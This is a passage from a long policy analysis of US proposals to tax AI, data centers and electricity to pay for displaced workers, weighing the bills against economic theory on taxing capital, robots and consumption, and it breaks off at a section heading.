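Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee, would also end bonus depreciation for new data centers, then add a tax that doesn't disappear over time. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper, describes the tax as a "low single-digit" percentage of data center operators' gross receipts. At 3 percent, an operator that rents out $2 billion of computing would owe $60 million.

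A company that runs its own AI in its own data center collects no rent, so a tax on receipts alone would miss it. For the largest operators and customers, Wyden's staff would calculate minimum taxable receipts from the data center's costs. Suppose a data center's buildings and equipment lose $1 billion in value in a year, and it spends $500 million on wages, electricity and other running costs. With a 20 percent markup for profit, its deemed receipts would be $1.8 billion, and a 3 percent tax would come to $54 million. The staff suggested applying this minimum to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets and to data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

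Wyden's tax would cover some AI that a token tax would miss. An insurer that runs a downloaded open-weight model on rented servers buys no tokens, but the servers' operator would still owe tax on the rent. If the insurer ran the model on a few machines of its own, it would probably owe nothing, because the white paper exempts small corporate IT departments. The tax would also apply to much that isn't AI, such as a hospital's rented storage, unless Congress wrote more exceptions.

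Lautz and colleagues object that a low tax on receipts can be a very high tax on profit. An operator with $1 billion in receipts and $900 million in costs would pay 40 percent of its profit under a 4 percent tax. If its costs were $980 million, the tax would be twice its profit. The white paper answers that the tax would fall mainly on some of the world's most valuable corporations, which can afford it. That answer is reasonable for Microsoft or Amazon, but a smaller company that rents computing to them on thin margins would have to raise its prices or lose money.

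The Real Estate Roundtable complains in *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) that assets used for data centers would get slower deductions than the same assets used for other purposes. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supports the tax, urges Wyden to add a tax on energy use in its *Response to Senator Wyden’s Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026). Wyden's plan is moderate by the standards of the debate. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt new data center construction, according to Becker's *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (2026).

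Wyden published draft legislation in October, along with a separate bill on unemployment insurance. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the insurance bill would create "Transition Wages" for people displaced by AI while they study or retrain, and a jobseeker's allowance that covers gig workers. It has the support of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Neither Casar's bill nor Kelly's had his support when introduced. The excise would help pay for worker assistance, but the October announcement gives no tax rate.

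### Warren would tax the electricity

In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a simpler proposal to tax the energy that AI data centers use and invest the money in people (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). The Miami Herald quotes her reasoning: "the bigger the data center, the more they pay."

An August bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Thomson Reuters. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe $8.76 million. But her plan is not mainly a worker fund. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would send a fifth of the revenue to the Superfund, which cleans up toxic waste sites, and another share to highways.

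Electricity is easier to measure than tokens or the receipts of a company that sells to itself, though an operator with its own gas turbines would need its own meter. The larger problem is that electricity use is a poor guide to how much money AI makes or how many jobs it replaces. If one 100-megawatt data center earns $200 million a year from storage and another earns $1 billion from AI, each owes $8.76 million, which is 4.4 percent of receipts for the first and 0.9 percent for the second. If better chips let the second one do twice as much clerical work on the same power, its tax doesn't change.

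A tax on data centers' electricity use may be a suitable way to charge for strain on the grid, but it is a poor way to finance a worker fund that is supposed to grow as more workers are displaced.

Virginia has already tried taxing data centers. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the country's first excise on data center electricity, which lawmakers paired with the existing sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The state now taxes companies for running data centers while giving them a tax break for building them, evidently because lawmakers thought they still had to attract the industry.

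### Data centers can move before they are built

Companies can't move a finished data center out of the country, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Wyden's plan is vulnerable to this because it mainly taxes new construction. To protect businesses that built before the boom, it exempts the share of a data center's assets that predates 2024, except for the largest companies. Owners would therefore often pay less tax on older data centers, even though those can't be moved.

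A tax on AI sales could cover every American customer, wherever the servers are, while a tax on American data centers would miss an Ohio insurer's use of a model running in Canada. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff leave foreign data centers for further consideration, but they would tax services provided to US customers from data centers in space.

They answer the relocation argument by saying that the largest cloud companies were set to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026 "with no end in sight," and that barriers other than tax may keep much of the work in the United States. Companies need power, chips and permits, which they can't get just anywhere. Those needs would probably matter more than a low tax. But if companies move the work abroad anyway, the worker fund loses the revenue and American workers still face competition from the AI.

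### Sanders would take half the company

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz argue that generative AI companies should pay tax in their own stock. A loss-making developer may be short of cash, but it can still issue shares. If it later makes a fortune, the public will already own part of it. Tax officials can also collect, say, 5 percent of a private company's shares without knowing what the company is worth.

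Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a far-reaching version of this idea in June 2026 in a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). He introduced it with a warning that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs (Fortune, 2026). The bill rests on a broader claim, that the public should share in the wealth because AI gets its value from humanity's collective books, art, code and ideas. That reasoning would apply even if nobody lost a job.

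The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, operators of AI data centers, makers of AI chips, and manufacturers of advanced robots. Each company would issue enough new shares to the Treasury for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million. A founder who held 10 percent would keep the same number of shares but own 5 percent of the company.

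A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. This gives a growing firm a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, or to sell itself to a bigger company that has already handed over its shares.

The tax, often called a one-time tax, applies again whenever the company issues more stock, including stock for employees. Suppose that after the first payment a developer is worth $20 billion, half of it government-owned, and it then raises $2 billion from new investors. The government must still own half of the company, now worth $22 billion, so its share rises to $11 billion. The new investors own $2 billion, and the earlier private owners' share falls from $10 billion to $9 billion. For every $2 the company raises by selling stock, the earlier private owners lose $1 to the government. This would hurt most at loss-making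 developers, which depend on new investment. They could borrow instead, but lenders are usually wary of companies without profits.

Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days, so that the government didn't end up with half of Google Search or Amazon's stores. The separated company could not do any other business, share directors with its former parent or be owned by a company outside AI. Microsoft, for example, would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time for such a breakup, especially for Google, whose AI is now part of its search engine. The tax would apply on the deadline even if a company hadn't separated its AI operations by then.

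### Where the dividend would come from

Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on direct payments, health care, education or housing. The bill doesn't set a dividend. The often-quoted $1,000 per person is an outside estimate, which happens to match what Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025.

Paying $1,000 each to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion. At a 5 percent payout, the fund would need to hold $6.8 trillion in stock. If that were a half stake, the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion combined, which isn't absurd at boom prices if chipmakers are included. But if AI shares fell by a quarter and stayed there, the payment would drop to $750.

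The harder problem is getting cash from the shares, because many AI companies pay no dividends and, under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. If the companies did start paying dividends, private shareholders would get as much as the government, so the companies would have to distribute $680 billion to send $340 billion to the fund. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together earned $414 billion in US profit in 2025, including profit from their advertising and retail businesses.

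The fund's managers could still sell some shares, because the bill doesn't forbid it. If the stock grew faster than 5 percent a year, the fund could keep its value while selling enough to cover the payments. That would work well in a long boom, but in a slump the managers would have to sell at low prices or pay less, possibly just as unemployment was rising. Private companies are also harder to value for the payout than for the tax. The Treasury could use the price from a company's latest funding round, which might be far above what the fund could get by selling a large block of stock.

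### The government as owner and regulator

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. It would place representatives on company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The representatives could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests. Supporters see this as a main advantage of owning shares over collecting a tax, because a public representative could oppose a dangerous release or a mass layoff before it happened.

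But the government also regulates these companies and buys their products. A safety rule that lowered their share prices would cut everyone's dividend, so politicians who had promised voters $1,000 a year might be reluctant to approve it. Sanders' bill would bar the fund from bailing out a failing AI company or coordinating competitors, require the commission to publish its votes, and bar former commissioners from working for an AI company for five years. These safeguards deal well with personal corruption, but the government would still have its own interest in high AI profits.

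The commission's independence is also uncertain. The president could remove members only for cause, but the Supreme Court has narrowed that kind of protection in recent years. Without it, a president could gain enormous influence over every large AI company.

Opponents would surely challenge the tax itself in court. They could argue that it takes private property without compensation, or that it is a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Sanders' drafters call it an excise on AI activity, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal excise on doing business as a corporation. That tax was 1 percent of income, though, and the Court has never ruled on one that takes half of a company. A much smaller stake would be easier to defend and would do less damage to a company's ability to raise money.

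### Wealth funds without a 50 percent tax

Sanders' bill cites OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, but neither company's quoted words mention giving up half its stock. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth." The fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, so it would depend less on a few share prices. OpenAI did not say where the initial money would come from.

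The same paper suggested that governments rely more on capital gains and corporate income taxes as payrolls shrink, and consider taxing automated labor, but it set no rates. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, has proposed an "AI Dividend," which would also share AI's gains with the public in cash.

A universal dividend spreads the money thinly. A clerk who loses a $60,000 job would get the same $1,000 as a colleague who keeps theirs. The same $340 billion, divided among 10 million displaced workers, would come to $34,000 each.

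## The case for changing general taxes rather than taxing AI

Many economists agree that displaced workers will need help but oppose a special tax on AI to pay for it. They would use broad taxes, such as those on all consumption or all profits, and let companies choose between software and clerks on cost alone. Their reasoning goes back to a theorem from 1971, and much of the theory since then is about when it fails.

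### Why economists avoid taxing what businesses buy

Suppose an insurer can process a batch of windshield claims for $100 with clerks or $40 with AI. A batch of flood claims, which are harder, costs $100 with clerks or $98 with AI. Without a tax, the insurer uses AI for both. A 3 percent tax on AI raises the cost of the windshield claims to $41.20, so the insurer still uses AI and the government collects $1.20. But the tax would raise the cost of the flood claims to $100.94, so the insurer uses clerks instead. The government collects nothing on those claims, and the economy uses $100 worth of work to do what $98 worth of computing could have done.

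Nobody receives the missing $2. A tax on insurance premiums could raise the same $1.20 without that $2 loss, because policyholders would pay the tax however the insurer processed its claims. A tax on the insurer's pure profit, meaning the profit beyond what investors need to put up the money, could also do this. An insurer that keeps 79 cents of each dollar of pure profit still earns the most by choosing the cheaper method.

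Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this in 1971. According to their production efficiency theorem, a government that can tax every consumer good and every type of labor at its own rate should not tax what businesses buy from each other. This holds even if the government wants to redistribute income and every available tax does some economic damage. The government could achieve the same goals with less damage by taxing what people buy and earn instead of the insurer's AI.

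At the starting rates in H.R. 10044, the waste would be small, because the insurer would go back to clerks only where AI's advantage is about 3 percent or less. But the waste grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a 30 percent tax would waste about a hundred times as much as a 3 percent tax while raising at most ten times as much money. The theorem is therefore a weak objection to Casar's opening rates but a strong one to any rate high enough to save many clerks' jobs.

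The example also assumes that the clerks who no longer process flood claims find other work worth $100. In the theorem's model, everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. If the clerks stay unemployed, the $98 spent on computing has freed up labor that nobody uses.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this reasoning to an economy in which machines can eventually do almost all paid work. In the first stage, wages make up a shrinking share of national income but people still do the consuming, so the government should mainly tax consumption. In the second stage, a growing share of output goes to AI systems, or to a few owners who reinvest nearly everything. The government then has to tax capital directly, because much of the output never reaches human consumers.

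They expect taxes on wages to fade because of a ceiling on what those taxes can raise. Let *a* be capital's share of income and *e* the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage by which people cut back their work when take-home pay falls by 1 percent. Taxing wages at rate *t* raises *t*(1 − *a*) of GDP, but a higher *t* also makes people work less, which shrinks GDP. Revenue peaks when the tax rate is 1/(1 + *e*(1 − *a*)), and at that point it equals this share of GDP:

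(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

The table shows this calculation for two values of *a*. The middle columns use an elasticity of 0.5, and the last two show how much the result depends on the elasticity.

| Capital's share (*a*) | Tax rate that raises the most | Ceiling, *e* = 0.5 | Ceiling, *e* = 0.25 | Ceiling, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | 46% of GDP | 52% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 18% of GDP | 19% | 17% |

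All US taxes, including state and local ones, come to about 25 percent of GDP. If capital's share of income is 40 percent, a tax on wages could in principle raise that much. At 80 percent, labor receives only 20 percent of income, so even a 91 percent tax on wages would fall short, almost regardless of how people responded to it.

These ceilings are shares of a GDP that the tax has already reduced by discouraging people from working. In the first row, with the capital stock held constant, a 77 percent tax would leave output about 36 percent lower than it would be with no tax, so the practical limit is well below 46 percent.

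On the other hand, AI that doubled capital's share would presumably also make the economy much bigger. If GDP grew to two and a half times its current size, 18 percent of it would be worth about as much as 46 percent of today's GDP. Korinek and Lockwood accept that total wages could rise or fall. Their ceiling means labor tax revenue would shrink relative to the economy, which is a problem if people expect public spending to keep pace, but it doesn't mean the government would run out of money.

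### What a consumption tax would and wouldn't reach

A steady tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax of 25 percent of the pre-tax price is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both. A clerk who spends an entire $60,000 salary pays $12,000 under either system, and a shareholder who lives off AI stock pays too. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because money is taxed at the same rate whether it is spent today or in ten years. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing every US tax with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, compared with 31 percent for a single tax on personal income.

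A consumption tax takes a larger share of poorer people's income because they spend more of it. The model corrects for this by giving everyone an equal payment. With a 10 percent tax and average spending of $60,000, each person would get $6,000 back. Someone who spends $30,000 would come out $3,000 ahead, and someone who spends $300,000 would lose $24,000. If the government reserved the money for displaced workers instead, a cashier who kept a low-paid job and spent $30,000 would pay $3,000 in tax and get nothing back.

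Korinek and Lockwood also show that, in their model, a government can replace a tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax without making anyone worse off. The normal return is the minimum investors need to earn to invest. Their proof assumes that each person's earning power stays the same over time and that everyone can borrow freely, and neither is true of a laid-off clerk. Someone without savings gains nothing from a lower tax on savings but still pays the higher consumption tax. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to designing the tax system as a whole, but not to deciding who should pay for layoffs.

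In the first stage, the exemption for business purchases of tokens described earlier would leave Casar's levy with little to tax, since it mainly targets AI that big companies use. Taxes on computing hardware and robots would mostly come in the second stage, because they would discourage useful investment before then.

In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. The government has to decide how much of that capital to take each year for people and how much to let grow. In the simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, and AI capital grows quickly, the rate rises to about 11 percent. These results are of little use to the next Congress, but the problem behind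 them already exists on a small scale, because a consumption tax raises little from owners who spend little of their wealth. A founder worth $50 billion who spends $50 million a year would owe $12.5 million under a 25 percent consumption tax, or 0.025 percent of that fortune.

The Brookings Institution's page for *Public finance in the age of AI* says that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. The business exemption would benefit any company that sells AI mainly to other companies. But the exemption follows directly from a theorem that predates Anthropic by half a century, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested a tax without it.

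### Taxing only the exceptional profits

Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage. Rents are returns beyond what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. They can come from a monopoly or from owning something nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset. If a company would have invested without the extra return, taxing that return doesn't change its decision.

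A cash-flow tax is the textbook way to separate rents from normal returns. The company deducts the full cost of an investment at once but may not deduct interest. Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year and a developer spends $100 million on a model. At a 21 percent tax rate, the deduction saves the developer $21 million. If the model brings in $110 million a year later, the tax is $23.1 million, which is worth $21 million at the start, so the government has taken nothing from an ordinary investment. If the model brings in $300 million, the tax is $63 million, and the government gets 21 percent of the $190 million above the required return.

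This works only if the government also shares the losses, and at present a developer with no taxable profit does not receive the $21 million when it invests. It is also hard to tell whether a company earned $300 million because it has a monopoly or because it was the one in three whose risky investment succeeded. A very high tax on successful companies would discourage others from making similar investments.

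### Models that favor a small tax on machines

The 1971 theorem assumes that a government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn, not on what job they do. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) shows that this limit is enough to justify a temporary tax on robots. The paper defines robots as anything that replaces workers in routine jobs and makes workers in other jobs more productive.

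Suppose clerks earn $30 an hour and analysts $90, and the government wants to top up clerks' incomes but can see only what people earn in a year. An analyst can match a full-time clerk's income in a third of the hours, so a generous top-up would tempt some analysts to work less and claim it. If a robot tax moved wages to $33 and $88, an analyst would need three-eighths of the hours, so claiming the top-up would be less tempting and the government could be more generous to clerks. Raising the robot tax slightly above zero reduces output very little and already brings this benefit, so the best rate is above zero as long as some people still do routine work.

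Rebelo and colleagues put the best robot tax rate at 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the decade from 2028, 0.6 percent in the decade from 2038 and zero after that. In their model, people choose an occupation when they start work and can never change it. The tax protects those who chose routine jobs before automation became cheap, so the rate falls to zero as they retire. If retraining worked well for adults, much of this reason for a robot tax would disappear, which weakens it as an argument for a tax that funds retraining. Bill Gates's argument about lost revenue does not apply in the model, because automation raises total tax revenue there.

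Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, arrive at a similar figure with fewer assumptions about how machines and workers combine in production. Using estimates of how industrial robots changed American wages at different income levels, they calculate that the robot tax that best complements the income tax is between 3.78 and 6.42 percent. For Chinese imports, which affected wages about as much, the same formula gives at most 0.12 percent, because imports are a far larger part of the economy than robots and each dollar of them widens the wage gap less. The right tax on AI would likewise depend on how much inequality each dollar of AI spending adds. Companies are spending a great deal on AI, which lowers that amount for any given total effect on inequality.

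*Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article by Dizikes (2022), gives a lower range for the same paper, 1 to 3.7 percent. That range was already in MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019), so it probably comes from an older draft. Werning told MIT News that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." He and Costinot show that the best rate can fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

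Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. The policy can switch from a subsidy to a tax because routine workers tend to earn middling wages, so robots that replace them widen the gap with better-paid professionals but narrow the gap with low-paid manual workers. In an earlier version, Thuemmel (2018), the optimal tax was positive and became negligible as robots got cheaper, so the timing isn't robust. The clearer finding in the 2023 article is that changing the income tax achieves most of the possible gain, while treating robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

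*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, by Nakatani and Miyamoto, compares economies that have fully adjusted to automation and finds that the best tax rates on robots and capital income are both zero. The comparison leaves out the years of adjustment, when displaced workers most need financial support.

| Model | Best tax on machines | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero | Today's workers can't change occupation, but future workers can choose |
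| Costinot and Werning | 3.78% to 6.42% | One income tax schedule for all jobs; robots widen wage gaps |
| Thuemmel | A subsidy at first, a tax later | Robots affect high and low wage gaps in opposite ways |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Zero | Only the long run counts |

The 2 and 3 percent starting rates in H.R. 10044 look modest next to the positive rates in the table, but the table's rates rest on evidence about industrial robots, which mostly hurt lower-paid workers. If AI mainly replaces analysts and programmers, taxing it would protect better-paid workers, and the same reasoning could favor subsidizing it.

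*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), a paper by three economists, finds that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, for example when a paralegal would be as well off working in a warehouse. The economists think rapid progress in AI could soon bring this about. By their reasoning, a government that cares mainly about inequality should watch how office workers' pay compares with manual workers' pay before it taxes AI.

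### When leaving automation alone is a defect

Most of these economists see it as an advantage that a profit tax doesn't change how much a company automates, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) treats this as a failure. Its argument starts from an externality that Faivre and Cen also discuss. A company that lays people off saves their whole wage but bears only a tiny part of the resulting fall in consumer spending. If an insurer lays off a clerk who earns $60,000, and the clerk then spends $30,000 less a year, the insurer might lose $50 of that in premiums, while other businesses lose the rest. Because every company makes the same calculation, together they automate more than is good even for their own profits.

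A proportional profit tax can't correct this. If automating a task adds $100 to profit, a 30 percent tax leaves $70, and the company still automates. A charge on each automated task can make the company stop automating. Sending the profit tax revenue to workers doesn't help either, at least in this model, because no single company's decision changes how much money workers get.

The argument depends on how much spending disappears. If AI makes insurance cheaper, policyholders have more to spend elsewhere, and a central bank can cut interest rates when demand is weak. A corrective tax would have to match the remaining loss, which nobody has measured well. A government that only wants to fund benefits and courses can still use the profit tax.

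A third possibility is to tax the workers who gain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) calculates what tax on people whose skills AI complements would keep the wages of the people it replaces at their old level. As AI gets more productive, the rate rises from zero to a peak and then falls, so compensation is hardest to afford in the middle of the transition, before the gains are large. The tax office would also have to tell the two groups apart, which a normal income tax can't do.

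### Why a token tax might fade

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare most of the taxes in this debate within one model. They rank policies by how much they reduce inequality as AI improves. In each case, the government hands out the revenue equally. They don't give optimal rates, because they deliberately leave open how much inequality a society should accept.

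A token tax works well at first, perhaps even better than a general capital tax, because a few companies own the leading models. Its effect later vanishes because AI software becomes so abundant that it earns almost none of the economy's income. The income goes instead to whatever is still scarce, which is labor and physical capital if some essential tasks still need people, or computers and robots if AI can do everything. Taxes on capital income keep working in both cases, as does universal basic capital, which gives every citizen an unsellable ownership share in capital. Consumption taxes also work, but less strongly, because they don't target the most concentrated income.

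The ranking depends on sharply separating software from hardware, but real prices combine the two. When a law firm buys tokens, part of the price pays for chips and electricity. A percentage tax on token sales would therefore also reach some of the income from hardware, and its revenue would probably fade more slowly than the model suggests.

Growiec and colleagues recognize that capital is hard to tax in practice because it moves across borders much more easily than workers do. Land can't move, and taxing it distorts economic decisions very little. But natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 percent of national income, so even a heavy tax on them would raise a limited amount.

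### Taxing labor and capital alike

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known argument for fixing the tax code itself in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Rebelo and colleagues used a different measure and estimated the effective tax on robots at 3.8 percent before that law and 1.8 percent after it.

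The insurer's flood claims illustrate the problem with such a gap. The clerks cost the insurer $100, but if a quarter of that is tax, they receive about $75. The AI costs $98, so the insurer buys it. This does no harm if the clerks then find equally productive work. But if they end up unemployed, the economy has used $98 worth of computing to replace work that people would have done for $75. Acemoglu and his coauthors call such software "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace someone but adds little to output.

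In their model, the best rates are about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, close to the reverse of the present pattern. Congress could move toward those rates by cutting payroll taxes and ending accelerated depreciation. They recommend a special tax on automation, at around 10 percent, only if Congress can't change the general rates, and only on tasks where machines have barely any advantage over people.

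Korinek and Lockwood would leave the normal return to capital untaxed in the current economy, so they disagree sharply with Acemoglu and his coauthors about depreciation. Immediate deduction of investment is half of a well-designed cash-flow tax, which makes it a good rule in Korinek and Lockwood's framework, but Acemoglu and his coauthors see it as a subsidy for replacing people. Much of the difference comes from how they think savers respond to tax. In Korinek and Lockwood's framework, a permanent tax on capital eventually leaves the economy with much less capital. In the framework Acemoglu and his coauthors use, saving responds to tax about as much as work does, so there is no reason to exempt saving and tax work heavily.

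Both sides have reason to dislike the present combination of rules, because it creates a subsidy that neither theory supports. A company that borrows to buy servers can deduct their full cost immediately and then deduct the interest too. If it borrows $100 million at 10 percent, the interest deduction saves it another $2.1 million a year in tax on an investment whose normal return is already untaxed.

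The case that the tax code favors automation is stronger now than in 2020 because of the tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Under the 2017 law, the share of equipment costs that companies could deduct immediately had been falling since 2023 and was down to 40 percent. The new law permanently restored it to 100 percent. It also let companies immediately deduct domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, and loosened the limit on interest deductions. Payroll tax rates stayed the same.

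Taxing labor and capital equally would not by itself pay for retraining or benefits. If Congress raised taxes on capital and used all the money to cut payroll taxes, employers would have less reason to replace workers, but no money would be left to help the workers they still replaced.

### What Congress could change

In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (June 2024), International Monetary Fund staff opposed special taxes on AI, arguing that they would be hard to administer and would slow productivity growth. They wanted governments to strengthen taxes on capital income instead, and to reconsider tax breaks that encourage companies to replace workers. They wrote this two years before H.R. 10044 was introduced, when AI could do far less office work than it can now.

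A broad consumption tax would raise by far the most money. Americans consume about two-thirds of a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, so a 1 percent tax on all of it would raise around $200 billion a year. Even with large exemptions, that is several times the $30 billion that Kelly's fund would start with. But the United States has no federal sales or value-added tax, and Congress would need time to set one up. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the capacity for one before it is needed. They add, crediting the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl, that the change may be smaller than it looks, because the income tax already exempts much retirement saving and so works partly like a consumption tax. Weinzierl (2025), *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible scale of the coming reforms to the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax.

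Corporate tax would be quicker to change. If Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had paid the full 21 percent on their 2025 US profits, the Treasury would have collected $69 billion more that year, although much of that is tax they have only postponed. Even doubling the rate would raise little from AI companies if, as RAND's Price and Suresh warn, competition keeps their profits low. In that case the gains would go to customers through lower prices. A consumption tax could still reach those gains when people spent what they saved.

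The government could also buy shares. Korinek and Lockwood favor public investment funds as insurance, because the shares would pay off most if wages and labor tax revenue collapsed. They would use ordinary tax revenue to buy the shares. In theory, a surprise one-time tax on existing capital, which is close to what Senator Sanders proposes, would do even less damage because owners can't undo past investments. Korinek and Lockwood reject such a tax as impractical because investors would expect the government to do it again.

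Casar objects that none of these options ties the tax to the cause of the job losses. Under a 1 percent consumption tax, a home health aide who spends $30,000 a year would pay about $300 to help people displaced by AI, whether or not the aide had gained anything from AI. Economists can answer that a token tax would also cost the aide money, by raising the price of insurance and everything else that companies produce with AI. A tax on exceptional profits would put more of the cost on the people who gain most from AI but, like Kelly's excess profits tax, it couldn't collect money from the developers until they made a profit.

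## The case against any new tax, and other ways to pay for retraining

Most economists who oppose a special tax on AI still expect the government to need a new source of money. Another group thinks Congress should not add any tax because of AI, at least for now. Its best-known members work at three Washington think tanks: the Tax Foundation, the Cato Institute and ITIF. Adam Michel, Cato's director of tax policy studies, writes in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026), "Taxing the machine to help the worker gets the economics backward."

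Republican politicians disagree about taxing AI companies. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), "If you start to tax it, you slow it down." But Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad." President Trump has made remarks that support both sides. In June 2026 he wanted AI firms to "give something back to the public," a remark Michel cites with dismay. Later that month, when a reporter asked whether truckers could lose their jobs to AI, he answered, "Right now, they're not," according to Boak (2026), in *One of the Democratic Party’s brightest stars is co-founding a group*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that the White House had played down the risk of widespread job losses. An administration that expects few layoffs has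 little reason to set up a fund for laid-off workers, even if it thinks AI companies owe the public something.

### Growth and ordinary tax revenue

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu argues that AI can displace millions of workers only if it is very productive, in which case it should also raise incomes and the revenue from existing taxes. He adds that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits. Iselin and Nunn (2026) give him some support in a Yale Budget Lab paper, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. They project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, about 4 percent of what the government raised in fiscal 2025 and seven times what Kelly's fund would start with. They warn that the gain could be smaller if income shifts from labor to capital.

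Muresianu concedes that the Congressional Budget Office already assumes productivity will grow by 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year. If AI only delivers that growth, the revenue is already in the budget forecasts and there is nothing extra for displaced workers. Even if there is extra revenue, no law directs it to them. With an annual deficit above $1.4 trillion, aid for displaced workers would compete with every other claim on the budget, which is why supporters of a levy want to earmark its revenue.

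Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, uses labor's share of national income to support ITIF's argument that the tax base is safe. That share, now about 57 percent, would have to drop by 5 points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by only about 0.1 percent a year.

I don't think a one-year fall in revenue is the right test, though.

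Suppose labor income is taxed at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and labor's share of income falls by one point a year for a decade, from 57 to 47 percent. With ordinary economic growth, revenue would still rise every year. But by the end of the decade the government would collect about 6 percent less than if labor's share had stayed at 57 percent, which is roughly $330 billion a year at fiscal 2025 revenue levels. AI would have to make the economy about 7 percent bigger to make up the difference. It may well do so, but a steady loss like this would never show up in Ostertag's test.

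### Railroads, spreadsheets and unproven harm

Muresianu asks readers to imagine a 19th-century tax to slow railroads, or a 1980s tax on inventory software. Michel points to the spreadsheet, which let accountants move from adding up columns to better-paid analysis. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* cites the "bit tax," a 1990s proposal to tax data sent over networks, as a warning to anyone designing a token tax.

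These comparisons are a stronger argument against a tax meant to stop a technology than against a 2 or 3 percent tax meant to help the people it displaces. The accountants in Michel's example kept their jobs, but a worker fund would be for the clerks who used to do the adding up. Congress didn't charge software companies for those clerks' lost wages, but that is little evidence of how the clerks managed without help.

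Opponents also say that AI has not yet done the harm a levy is supposed to repair. Unemployment was 4.4 percent when Muresianu wrote, and he saw only weak evidence that AI was the main reason for slower entry-level hiring. Ostertag says at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation, but she cites an ITIF article from August 2017, years before AI could do work such as drafting a claims letter.

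### Who would pay, and who would write the rules

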